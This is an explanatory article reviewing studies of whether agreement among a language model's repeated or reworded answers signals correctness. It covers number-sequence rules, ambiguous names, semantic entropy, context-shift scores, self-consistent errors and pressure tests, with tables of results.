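Most people would continue the sequence 7, 11, 15 with 19. The rule 4x + 3 gives 7, 11 and 15 for x = 1, 2 and 3, and then 19. A less obvious rule is "3x bitwise-or 3". Bitwise-or compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 in every position where at least one of them has a 1. In binary, 3 is 0011, so if x starts at 2 the rule works like this:

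| x | 3x | 3x in binary | After bitwise-or with 0011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

The next number by this rule is 15. The researchers allowed eight types of rule, including straight-line rules like 4x + 3, powers, remainders and bitwise-or, each with two constants between 0 and 4. This gave 197 rules, few enough for a computer to run every one and find all the right continuations.

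In one conversation, the model saw the list of rule types, some worked examples and a new sequence, and had to reply with only the next number. (One example continues 0, 1, 2, 3 with 0, because a remainder rule can restart the count.) In a separate conversation, it saw the same sequence and had to write the rule as a line of Python code. The researchers ran the code and counted the two replies as consistent if the output was the original sequence followed by the number from the first conversation. The number 19 is consistent with the rule 4x + 3, and 15 is consistent with the bitwise-or rule. But 19 is inconsistent with the bitwise-or rule, even though each reply is right by itself.

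Bartsch and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, which they call a best case for consistency. They used three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 and dropped a fourth, davinci, because it found the right rule for only 6 percent of the unambiguous sequences.

| Model | Right rule (unambiguous) | Right next number (unambiguous) | Consistency (ambiguous) | "Random" baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
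| text-davinci-003 | 31.2% | 66.0% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50.3% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| gpt-4 | 59.1% | 78.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The more accurate models were also more consistent. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper gives conflicting counts of the ambiguous four-number sequences (57 and 140).

### What agreement showed about correctness

These consistency scores measure agreement, but they also depend partly on correctness. A pair of replies fails if the rule doesn't reproduce the original sequence, even if the rule leads to the model's number. Using the scores as evidence that consistent answers tend to be correct would therefore be circular.

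Another of the study's tests avoids this problem. It records separately whether the rule fitted the sequence and whether the rule's next number matched the number that the model gave. GPT-4's results, in percent, were as follows:

| Sequence | Rule fits, numbers match | Rule fits, no match | Rule doesn't fit, numbers match | Rule doesn't fit, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimal numbers | 70 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
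| Two decimal numbers | 88 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Four binary numbers | 23 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Two binary numbers | 19 | 15 | 0 | 66 |

With four decimal numbers, GPT-4's replies agreed in 72 percent of cases, and in 70 percent of all cases they agreed and its rule was right. The replies agreed in 97 percent of the cases with a right rule and 7 percent of the cases with a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of about 14, compared with 3 for the imaginary model in the previous section. For gpt-3.5-turbo, between 82 and 100 percent of agreeing pairs had a right rule, depending on the type of sequence.

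Agreement probably worked so well here for the reason C. I. Lewis gave for trusting independent witnesses. A wrong rule could lead to almost any number, so it will rarely lead to the one the model gave in another conversation.

However, a rule counts as right in this test if it is allowed and fits the numbers. Suppose someone wrote down 7, 11, 15 with the bitwise-or rule in mind. A model that answers 19 and explains it with 4x + 3 is consistent, but it has not found that person's rule. A model can be consistent by settling on one of several right answers, so its consistency doesn't show that its answer is the only right one.

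### The "random" baseline

GPT-4 scored 82 percent, far above the baseline of 15 percent. Bartsch and colleagues calculated the baseline from each model's accuracy on the unambiguous sequences, assuming that the model chooses its number and its rule independently and that each right option is equally likely.

The accuracy figures make the baseline too low. GPT-4 found the right rule for 59 percent of the unambiguous sequences, but its rule must have fitted at least 82 percent of the ambiguous ones, because a pair counted as consistent only if the rule fitted. The ambiguous sequences may have been easier. The grading also differed. On the unambiguous sequences, the model's code had to match the original exactly, so a different formula that produced the same numbers counted as wrong.

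The assumption of equal chances matters more. Suppose a model never makes mistakes and is given a sequence with two right continuations. If it independently chooses the more familiar option 90 percent of the time in each conversation, its number and its rule will agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82 percent, of cases, which is also GPT-4's score. At temperature 0, even a slight preference for the same option in both conversations would make the number and the rule agree every time.

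The scores show that the models weren't choosing evenly among the right answers, because even a perfectly accurate model that did so would agree with itself at most half the time. But a general habit of preferring simple rules could produce the same scores, so they don't show that a model's explanation is connected to how it got its answer.

A better baseline would measure the model's habits and calculate how much agreement they produce on their own. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023), the team had started on something similar, comparing the rate of consistency with how well a simple statistical method could predict the model's choices from features of the prompt. The published paper does not include that comparison. The team was also unsure whether rising consistency is good. It might mean that models explain themselves more truthfully, but it might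 also be a sign of growing self-knowledge, which the team thought could be undesirable.

### Changing the instructions and the notation

Bartsch and colleagues also tried to make the models less consistent by telling them to choose randomly if several rules fitted. In other versions, they asked for the most likely answer, or warned the model that it would have to give a matching reply in a separate conversation. They expected the random instruction to give the lowest consistency and the warning the highest, but the instructions made little difference. In early tests, telling the model to answer like GPT-1, GPT-3 or a smart human didn't change much either.

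They took this as strong evidence that the link between ability and consistency doesn't depend on the instructions. But the random instruction is a weak test at temperature 0. A model that gives 19 a probability of 51 percent and 15 a probability of 49 percent has followed the instruction almost perfectly, yet the software will print 19 every time.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating the probability of every allowed number directly from the model's token probabilities. It reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, strengthens models' habits in choosing numbers. So even a higher temperature might not make an assistant's choices random.

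Switching to binary had a much larger effect. With two-number sequences, the share of GPT-4's rules that fit the sequence fell from 91 to 34 percent. When a rule fit, the next number it predicted matched GPT-4's answer only 56 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for decimal numbers. So a model can give correct but inconsistent answers in two conversations, and this seems to happen more often when the task is hard for it.

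### The answers a model leaves out

A model that always answers 19 may still give 15 some probability. To check for this, Bartsch and colleagues looked at the output probabilities of text-davinci-003, the only model in the study for which OpenAI made them available. The model passed their test on a sequence if it gave every right answer it hadn't chosen a higher probability than any wrong answer. It passed between roughly 73 and 90 percent of the time for next numbers, depending on the worked examples in the prompt, but at most 30 percent of the time for rules, even when the researchers turned the task into multiple choice.

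They concluded that even a highly consistent model gives significant weight to other right answers, which ordinary sampling might pick just as easily. Their figures make that hard to believe for most of these answers. The median log probability was −13.8 for right answers that the model didn't choose and −20.7 for wrong ones. On the natural-log scale that OpenAI uses, those are probabilities of about one in a million and one in a billion. The model clearly distinguishes right numbers from wrong ones, but a user could repeat the question all day without getting an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

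Giving some probability to other right answers may not be inconsistent. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent if it gives some probability to every answer it would accept as valid when asked, and none to any other answer. By this definition, a model that answers 19 half the time and 15 half the time is fully consistent if it accepts both answers and no others.

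A user who can't see a model's probabilities can still ask it for alternative answers. The researchers asked the models to list up to five possible answers for each ambiguous sequence and measured recall, which is the share of the right answers that appeared in the list. Most of the listed answers were right, but recall never rose above 0.41 for next numbers or 0.49 for rules. The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, had the highest recall for rules. The researchers suggest that it had received less training on human feedback, which may narrow a model's range of answers.

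The prompt may partly explain the low recall. One of its examples tells the model to give "the next number and only the next number", and then to consider up to five answers. Recall also rose quickly as the researchers added more examples. Still, when an assistant gives a user a short list of alternatives, the list may be incomplete.

The models were also poor at judging their own consistency. The researchers showed each model its own rule and its own completed sequence and asked whether the two were consistent. The two older models answered yes too often, and GPT-4 answered no too often. The team's slides report better results for GPT-4's individual judgements. When it answered yes, it was right 97 percent of the time, but it identified only 82 percent of its consistent pairs. When davinci answered yes, it was right only 37 percent of the time.

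Bartsch and colleagues conclude that detecting inconsistencies is "helpful, but not sufficient" for evaluating a model's truthfulness. Their results support calling it helpful more strongly than one might expect, since agreement between a rule and a number was very good evidence that the rule fitted. It is not sufficient because a model can pass every test in the experiment without mentioning that there is another answer.

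### Names with two meanings

Number sequences are very different from everyday questions, and the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to ordinary language. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that can mean either a company or something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Disney. The models ranged from the small Gemma and Mistral to Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

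The experiment was designed to separate knowing a fact from applying it. The researchers first asked the models for information about each meaning of a name ("fruit Apple", "company Apple") and kept only the names for which every model could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that belongs to only one of the meanings, such as a company's founding year or a person's date of birth. They graded whether the model chose the right meaning, not whether the fact it gave was correct.

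The models chose the right meaning in 80 percent of cases, and in 90.5 percent when the question named the type of thing, as in "the founding year of company Apple". Sedova and colleagues also asked each model to group the names by what they have in common, to find out which meaning it preferred.

| | Without a hint | With the type named |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the preferred meaning | 85.4% | 99.0% |
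| Question about the other meaning | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Models tended to choose the meaning with the more popular Wikipedia page. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of them took the name to mean the company's founder, although all of them could describe him. When asked for the gender of Amazon, Mixtral replied that a company doesn't have one. An assistant might likewise take "Fallout" to mean the most popular game in the series.

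Even when asked directly, the models often didn't say that a name was ambiguous. When Sedova and colleagues asked whether a name could mean anything else, only Llama 3 said yes for all 49 names. For names other than those of animals and fruits, the models said yes no more than 53 percent of the time on average.

In the last part of the study, each model was asked to confirm facts taken from its own earlier replies. None of the models confirmed all of them. Llama 3 did best, confirming all its earlier information for more than 80 percent of the names. Mistral did worst, leaving more than 30 percent of the preferred meanings and 60 percent of the others unconfirmed.

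Some of the denials were wrong. GPT-3.5 said that 5 December 1901 was not Walt Disney's date of birth, and then gave 5 December 1901 as the correct date. A user who read only the denial would have rejected a correct answer. One likely reason for the mistake is that the prompt asked for a yes or no as well as an explanation, so the model answered "No" before it had written out the date.

### Newer models

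Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the number-sequence experiment on newer models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether ten models, including Gemini 2.5, later agree with their own output, but its questions come from standard benchmarks. The closest test of explanations is *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 solved up to 77 percent of them, compared with 73 percent for people who saw them as pictures.

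More than one rule can fit the examples in these puzzles, just as more than one can fit 7, 11, 15. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for colours, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but Gemini's answer for the new grid was wrong. The best models often relied on unintended rules like this, and found the intended ones considerably less often than people did.

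Each model gave its rule and its grid in the same reply. The grid followed from the rule in over 90 percent of the replies that Beger and colleagues checked, counting right and wrong grids together. If that rate also holds for the wrong grids alone, a match between rule and grid multiplies the odds that the grid is right by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The corresponding multiplier for GPT-4's separate conversations about number sequences was about 14.

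The two tasks differ in many ways, but part of the gap probably exists because a model that writes a rule and an answer together can make one fit the other. A user who wants to test an answer against its explanation would therefore do better to ask for the explanation in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer.

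## Benchmarks of clear factual questions

The question "Where does *Fallout 76* take place?" has one right answer. Researchers have studied self-consistency mostly on questions like this, because they can use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

### From majority voting to semantic entropy

Researchers first used agreement among a model's answers to improve accuracy. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had models work through each problem several times and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. Developers now also use agreement as a confidence score, as Ding explains in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). For example, a system may accept a cheap model's answer if the model gives it consistently and otherwise pass the question to a more expensive model.

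In 2023 Potsawee Manakul and colleagues used agreement between responses to look for false statements. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, generates several responses to the same prompt and measures how well they match, for instance by counting the word sequences they share. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method relies on models being more consistent about things they know. If a model invents a date of birth, for example, the date will probably change from one response to the next.

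Matching words is a crude test, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024. The method adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers that share a meaning before calculating the entropy (Ma, Pan and colleagues, *Semantic Energy*, 2025).

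Suppose a model gives five equally probable replies when asked for the capital of Turkey: "Ankara", "It's Ankara", "The capital is Ankara", "Istanbul" and "Izmir". Treated as five different strings, the replies have an entropy of 1.61, the highest possible for five replies. Grouped by meaning, they have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.95. If all five replies meant the same city, the entropy would be 0, whether that city was Ankara or Istanbul.

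### What a repeated answer is worth

The accuracy of repeated answers varies greatly between benchmarks. Ding analysed answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025. The students asked a model each question 50 times. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

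On 77 percent of these questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was right on 52 percent of those high-agreement questions, compared with 48 percent of all the questions. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right by only about 1.2.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but agreement among its answers was a stronger sign of a correct answer, with a multiplier of about 1.4. When the students told it to reason step by step, the multiplier rose to about 1.9, although Ding considers the improvement borderline. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for a position in the list, such as the third option.

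Agreement was a better sign of correctness on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. Across the models, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This fits C. I. Lewis's point about witnesses, since AIME has far more possible wrong answers.

The results are very different on a test that is easy for the models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. GPT-5 gave five identical answers to 92.8 percent of the questions, and its majority answer was right 99.0 percent of the time. Therefore, at most about one in 90 of its unanimous answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unanimous answers about as often and were nearly as accurate.

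Other results lie between these extremes. Figures from Ma and colleagues imply that when all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, that answer was right about 56 percent of the time on a set of Chinese questions and 75 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B, the figures were 77 and 86 percent.

So when a model gives the same answer five times, the chance that it is right may be 50 percent or 99 percent, depending mostly on how hard the question is for the model. On hard questions, repeated answers from a stronger model are not necessarily more reliable. In a smaller check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, Ding again found the strongest model overconfident.

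### Adding a neutral sentence

Repeating a question keeps its wording and context the same. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) argue in *Is This Your Final Answer?* that a well-supported answer should also stay the same when the context changes. They compare this to cross-examination, in which a lawyer asks about the same point in different ways to see whether a witness's story changes.

GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences that were on the same topic as a question but gave no hint about its answer. For example, the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" was put before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The experiment measured how far such sentences shifted the answers by comparing 30 answers to each question by itself with 30 answers to the question with such sentences in front, all at temperature 1.

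For short answers, their score, called C3, works out as

$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2,$$

apart from a small correction for the number of samples. Here $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$ to the plain question, and $q_a$ is the share that give it after a neutral sentence. If a model moves from 90 percent "Ankara" and 10 percent "Istanbul" to 60 and 40 percent, both shares change by 0.3 and the score is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91$. If it moves from always "Ankara" to always "Istanbul", the score is 0.

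Wu and colleagues compared C3 with three other measures on 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The other measures were sample agreement, agreement across reworded versions of the question, and the confidence score from 0 to 100 that a model generates when prompted. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, followed by the calibration error (lower is better).

| Benchmark | C3 | Sample agreement | Rewording | Self-report |
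|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 0.823 / 0.166 | 0.792 / 0.393 | 0.773 / 0.411 | 0.490 / 0.778 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 / 0.160 | 0.858 / 0.225 | 0.828 / 0.249 | 0.496 / 0.330 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 / 0.189 | 0.643 / 0.224 | 0.634 / 0.271 | 0.542 / 0.191 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 / 0.072 | 0.861 / 0.142 | 0.841 / 0.157 | 0.532 / 0.240 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 / 0.110 | 0.812 / 0.131 | 0.778 / 0.165 | 0.528 / 0.287 |
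| MMLU high school statistics | 0.597 / 0.338 | 0.577 / 0.382 | 0.547 / 0.406 | 0.496 / 0.378 |

Self-reported confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Sample agreement did much better, and C3 had a modestly higher AUROC than sample agreement. On SimpleQA Verified, C3 ranked a right answer above a wrong one in about three more of every hundred pairs than sample agreement did, though sample agreement did slightly better for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. C3 improved calibration more than it improved AUROC.

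The figures for rewording deserve little weight. For all 16 models on SVAMP, rewording has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than sample agreement and a calibration error exactly 0.015 higher. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amounts for every model.

The C3 formula also gives a score close to 1 to a model that spreads its guesses over many answers in the same way with and without the extra sentences, even though its answers rarely agree. This is hard to reconcile with the low calibration error on SimpleQA Verified, where most models fail most of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that avoids this problem by counting how often an answer to the plain question matches an answer given after a neutral sentence. Its AUROC was 0.813. That version is easier to trust, and a patient user could do something similar by hand.

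The extra sentences don't need to be clever, but they must not push the model towards an answer. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote them, the AUROC was 0.833, and with random text from the web it was still 0.801. To check for a push on the statistics questions, Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of 26 models with and without the sentences and found no consistent increase or decrease.

They also report that C3 tends to become more informative as models grow. However, their detailed results on SimpleQA Verified mostly show the opposite. C3's AUROC was 0.947 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.674 for Llama 3.1 405B, and sample agreement also fell, from 0.956 to 0.635. GPT-4.1 did worse than its two smaller versions on both measures.

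To see which questions cause trouble, they averaged accuracy and C3 over the 16 models and divided the questions at the median of each.

| | Answers stay the same | Answers shift |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Mastered | Brittle |
| Lower accuracy | Biased | Unlearned |

Most SimpleQA Verified questions were "unlearned", meaning that the models got them wrong and changed their answers. Agreement works well on such questions because the wrong answers vary. Many of the statistics questions were "mastered", but a cluster of them were "biased", meaning that the models kept giving the same wrong answer. This helps explain why the AUROC on that benchmark was only 0.597. Several of the HumanEval programming problems were "brittle". Wu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of them in training and memorised the solutions, though a model that had only partly learned a skill might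 produce the same results.

A user can see which column of the table her question falls into, but not which row. For example, if the answer stays the same after a neutral sentence, the model may have mastered the question or may be biased on it.

### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeating the question can't reveal. They asked each question once at temperature 0 and then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all the others had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They called all other wrong first answers inconsistent errors.

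One study tested nine Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

A larger model's unanimous answers can be slightly more reliable than a small model's even when repeating the questions exposes a smaller share of its errors. For example, a small model might get 60 out of 100 questions right, with 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, while a larger model gets 82 right, with 8 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones. If both models always repeat their right answers, a unanimous answer from the small model is right 86 percent of the time and one from the larger model 89 percent of the time. But repetition exposes 75 percent of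 the small model's errors and only 44 percent of the larger model's.

Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting errors. They built two test sets, one where all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and one where they were all inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs over both benchmarks and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
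|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero or close to it. The probes, which the researchers trained on answers already marked right or wrong, did much better than the other single-model methods, so the model's activity contains some information about these errors that its answers don't. But the probes also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, and worse still when the training questions came from the other benchmark.

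The last row of the table shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. They give the first model's answer to a second model, train another probe on the second model's activity and combine the two probes' scores. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors on SciQ rose from 0.825 to 0.879. A second model with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little.

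Different models often repeat different errors, which is the reason for checking one model's answers against another's. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure comes from one pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large and has presumably learned more facts. It still suggests that asking a different assistant can expose errors that asking the same one again cannot, although models also share some errors.

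Sampling a model repeatedly does not reveal an error if all the responses agree, and the share of such errors varies widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12 percent of its errors on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts responses as the same if they have the same meaning. It reports that the share of errors on which all responses agreed ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA to 99 percent on summaries of financial documents.

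Token probabilities can help when a model gives the same answer every time, because the model may still assign lower probabilities to the individual words. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, models were typically less certain of the tokens in unanimous wrong answers than in unanimous right ones on six of seven benchmarks. But on those six, 21 to 56 percent of the unanimous wrong answers had higher token-level certainty than the median unanimous right answer.

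Ma and colleagues use the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They argue that this conversion discards information, because probabilities only show how an answer compares with the alternatives the model considered. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, their method reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy, but it still missed many errors. Most users of an assistant can't see raw scores or token probabilities.

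The newest models in the studies described here are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The evidence about model size comes from much smaller models, so it may not hold for the strongest assistants of late 2026.

### Rewording the question

A user can also put the same question in different words. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rewording to divide confident errors into two kinds. If any rewording, change of instructions or change of sampling settings gets the right answer out of the model, they call the error a semantic illusion. If nothing does, they call it a confabulation. (This can be confusing, because researchers who work on semantic entropy use "confabulation" for errors that vary.)

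The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues tested models for the same failure to apply knowledge, using 30 rewordings of each question. They found that about ten rewordings were enough to classify most errors the same way as the full set.

Even when an error was correctable, most rewordings didn't correct it. For the median correctable error, about 17 percent of rewordings produced the right answer with a Gemma model and 13 percent with a Llama model. If rewordings work independently, someone who tries five has a 50 to 60 percent chance of seeing the right answer at least once. She would probably see it alongside several wrong ones, and a majority vote would still pick a wrong answer. So she can use rewording to notice such an error,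 but usually not to identify the right answer. Some of the corrections may also be lucky guesses, since the model had many attempts at each question.

Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing errors. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than replies in which the model admitted uncertainty, which already warn the user. The methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, probably because correcting confabulations requires information from outside the model.

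For multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options serves the same purpose as rewording. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer to a medical question. When the researchers shuffled the options, the version trained to follow instructions kept giving that answer and the other version did not, a difference that asking each model only once would have missed.

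A test must also avoid changing right answers, but rewording a question sometimes changes them. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but cause wrong answers. They used the rewordings only on questions that the tested model had first answered correctly.

| Model | Right answers lost to one rewording | Lost to at least one of five |
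|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30–48% | 71–87% |
| GPT-5 | 5–10% | 12–26% |

The ranges cover three benchmarks and two versions of the rewording model. These figures are close to the worst case, because the rewordings were designed to cause wrong answers, and some right answers would also have turned wrong by chance if the original question had been repeated. Still, a user who tries five wordings and rejects any answer that changes will sometimes reject a correct one, even with a strong model.

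### Right answers that give way under pressure

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

The interference in this experiment was stronger than the researchers' term "mild" suggests. Before answering, the model read replies from several other AI systems, all invented by the researchers, that confidently gave the same wrong answer. The model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when the invented systems all named another Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis.

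Xu and colleagues conclude that perfect sample agreement can hide a brittle belief. They propose to measure how firmly a model holds a belief by asking about related facts. If the model says that a railway started in Belfast, Maine, it should also know which county Belfast is in and whether the town is on the coast. Their score is

$$S = p_0 \times (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m},$$

where $p_0$ is how often the model answers the original question correctly and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are how often it answers each of the $m$ related questions correctly. Suppose a model always gets the original question right and gets four related ones right 100, 90, 80 and 10 percent of the time. Its score is $(1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/4}$, or about 0.52. An ordinary average of the four would be 0.70, so the formula penalises a single gap in the model's knowledge heavily.

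In their main tests, the researchers took questions that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35 percent with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. When invented peers put pressure on the models, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 percent in the low-scoring group across the four models. Facts with high scores also tended to be better known and easier, so the score may partly measure how familiar a fact is.

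A user can't apply the score directly, because calculating it requires the right answers to the original question and all the related ones. The researchers had another model write roughly eight related questions for each fact, checked them with a web search and had three experts review them. A user who could do all that could also look up the original answer.

The drop to 33.8 percent shows that pressure can make a model abandon a right answer. It is not evidence that agreement is a weak sign of truth, since all 995 repeated answers were right. Pressure would be a useful test of truth only if models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and the experiment included no wrong answers for comparison.

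This is an important difference from the neutral sentences Wu and colleagues used, which left average accuracy about the same on the statistics questions. To test the answer "Appalachia", the woman could begin a new conversation with a general remark about video games and then ask her question. If she instead writes "My nephew says it takes place in Boston", a change of answer may only show that the assistant defers to her nephew.

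The related questions can still be useful without an answer key, because a user can look for contradictions. When Xu and colleagues asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began, one model always answered "Belfast". When they asked it separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. Someone who knows nothing about Maine can see that the two replies can't both be right. But the original answer was correct, and the model was wrong to say that Belfast isn't in Waldo County. A contradiction like this is a good reason to look the fact up, but not to assume that the first answer was wrong.

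## Benchmarks of ambiguous questions

Studies have reached different conclusions about how well agreement among a model's sampled answers indicates truthfulness when a question has several readings or several right answers. In 2023 Cole and colleagues found that agreement was the best confidence score they tried on ambiguous questions. Tomov and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, found that it did little better than guessing. In April 2026 Goloburda and colleagues reported that it was weaker than on clear questions but still useful. All three studies took questions from the same collection of Google searches, so different topics can't explain the conflict.

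### Writing down a reading before answering

Cole and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to disambiguate each question before answering it. The prompt contained six solved examples, and the three ambiguous ones each gave a more precise version of the question, followed by the answer to that version. PaLM copied this pattern, so it might turn "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" into "Where does the Fallout 76 game take place?" and then answer "Appalachia". PaLM could interpret a question differently across ten samples, and the researchers compared only the final answers.

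The table shows the AUROC of three scores. Repetition is sample agreement, as defined earlier. Diversity is based on the number of different answers among the ten samples. Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the text it generated. SituatedQA is a set of questions that lack a time or a place.

| Questions | Likelihood | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Google searches | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
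| AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| SituatedQA, time missing | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| SituatedQA, place missing | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

Likelihood was slightly better than repetition on the clear questions and much worse on AmbigQA. As Cole and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is slightly biased against likelihood, because PaLM's output gets longer when it first writes out an interpretation of the question, and longer texts have lower probabilities whether or not the answer is right. This doesn't affect the result for repetition, which was almost as good on AmbigQA as on clear questions.

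They also measured how many questions an assistant could answer with each score if it answered only when its confidence was above some threshold and at least 80 percent of its answers had to be right. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, could answer 27.3 percent of the AmbigQA questions using likelihood and 52.9 percent using repetition. On clear questions the two scores worked almost equally well, at 70.7 and 71.2 percent.

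A user can get most of the benefit with fewer than ten samples. For PaLM on AmbigQA, the AUROC of repetition was 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five and 0.821 with ten.

These results depend on what counts as right. The main scoring rule counted an answer as right if it matched the answer to any reading of the question. Under a stricter rule, it had to match the answer to the listed reading worded most like the one PaLM had written down. The stricter rule lowered the AUROC of repetition on AmbigQA only from 0.821 to 0.812, but the effect on a cautious assistant could be much larger. On the SituatedQA questions with a missing time, the share that PaLM could answer at 80 percent accuracy fell from 13.5 to 2.4 percent.

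Even the strict rule checks an answer against the reading the model chose, which may not be the one the user meant. So the high AUROC shows only that a repeated answer is more likely to be right under some reading of the question.

The scores were also poor predictors of which questions were ambiguous. The best was right 58 percent of the time, on a set in which 53 percent of the questions were ambiguous. The researchers suspect that nearly every question is ambiguous to some degree. For example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for a country, but a fan in the host country may want to know the cities.

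### Near-chance results on multi-answer questions

Tomov and colleagues studied questions with several right answers and deliberately excluded underspecified ones. They used GPT-4.1 mini to reword each item in their two datasets, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions), so that it asked for exactly one of the right answers, as in "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" AmbigQA\* comes from AmbigQA, but the rewording turned questions whose meaning was unclear into requests for one item from a list.

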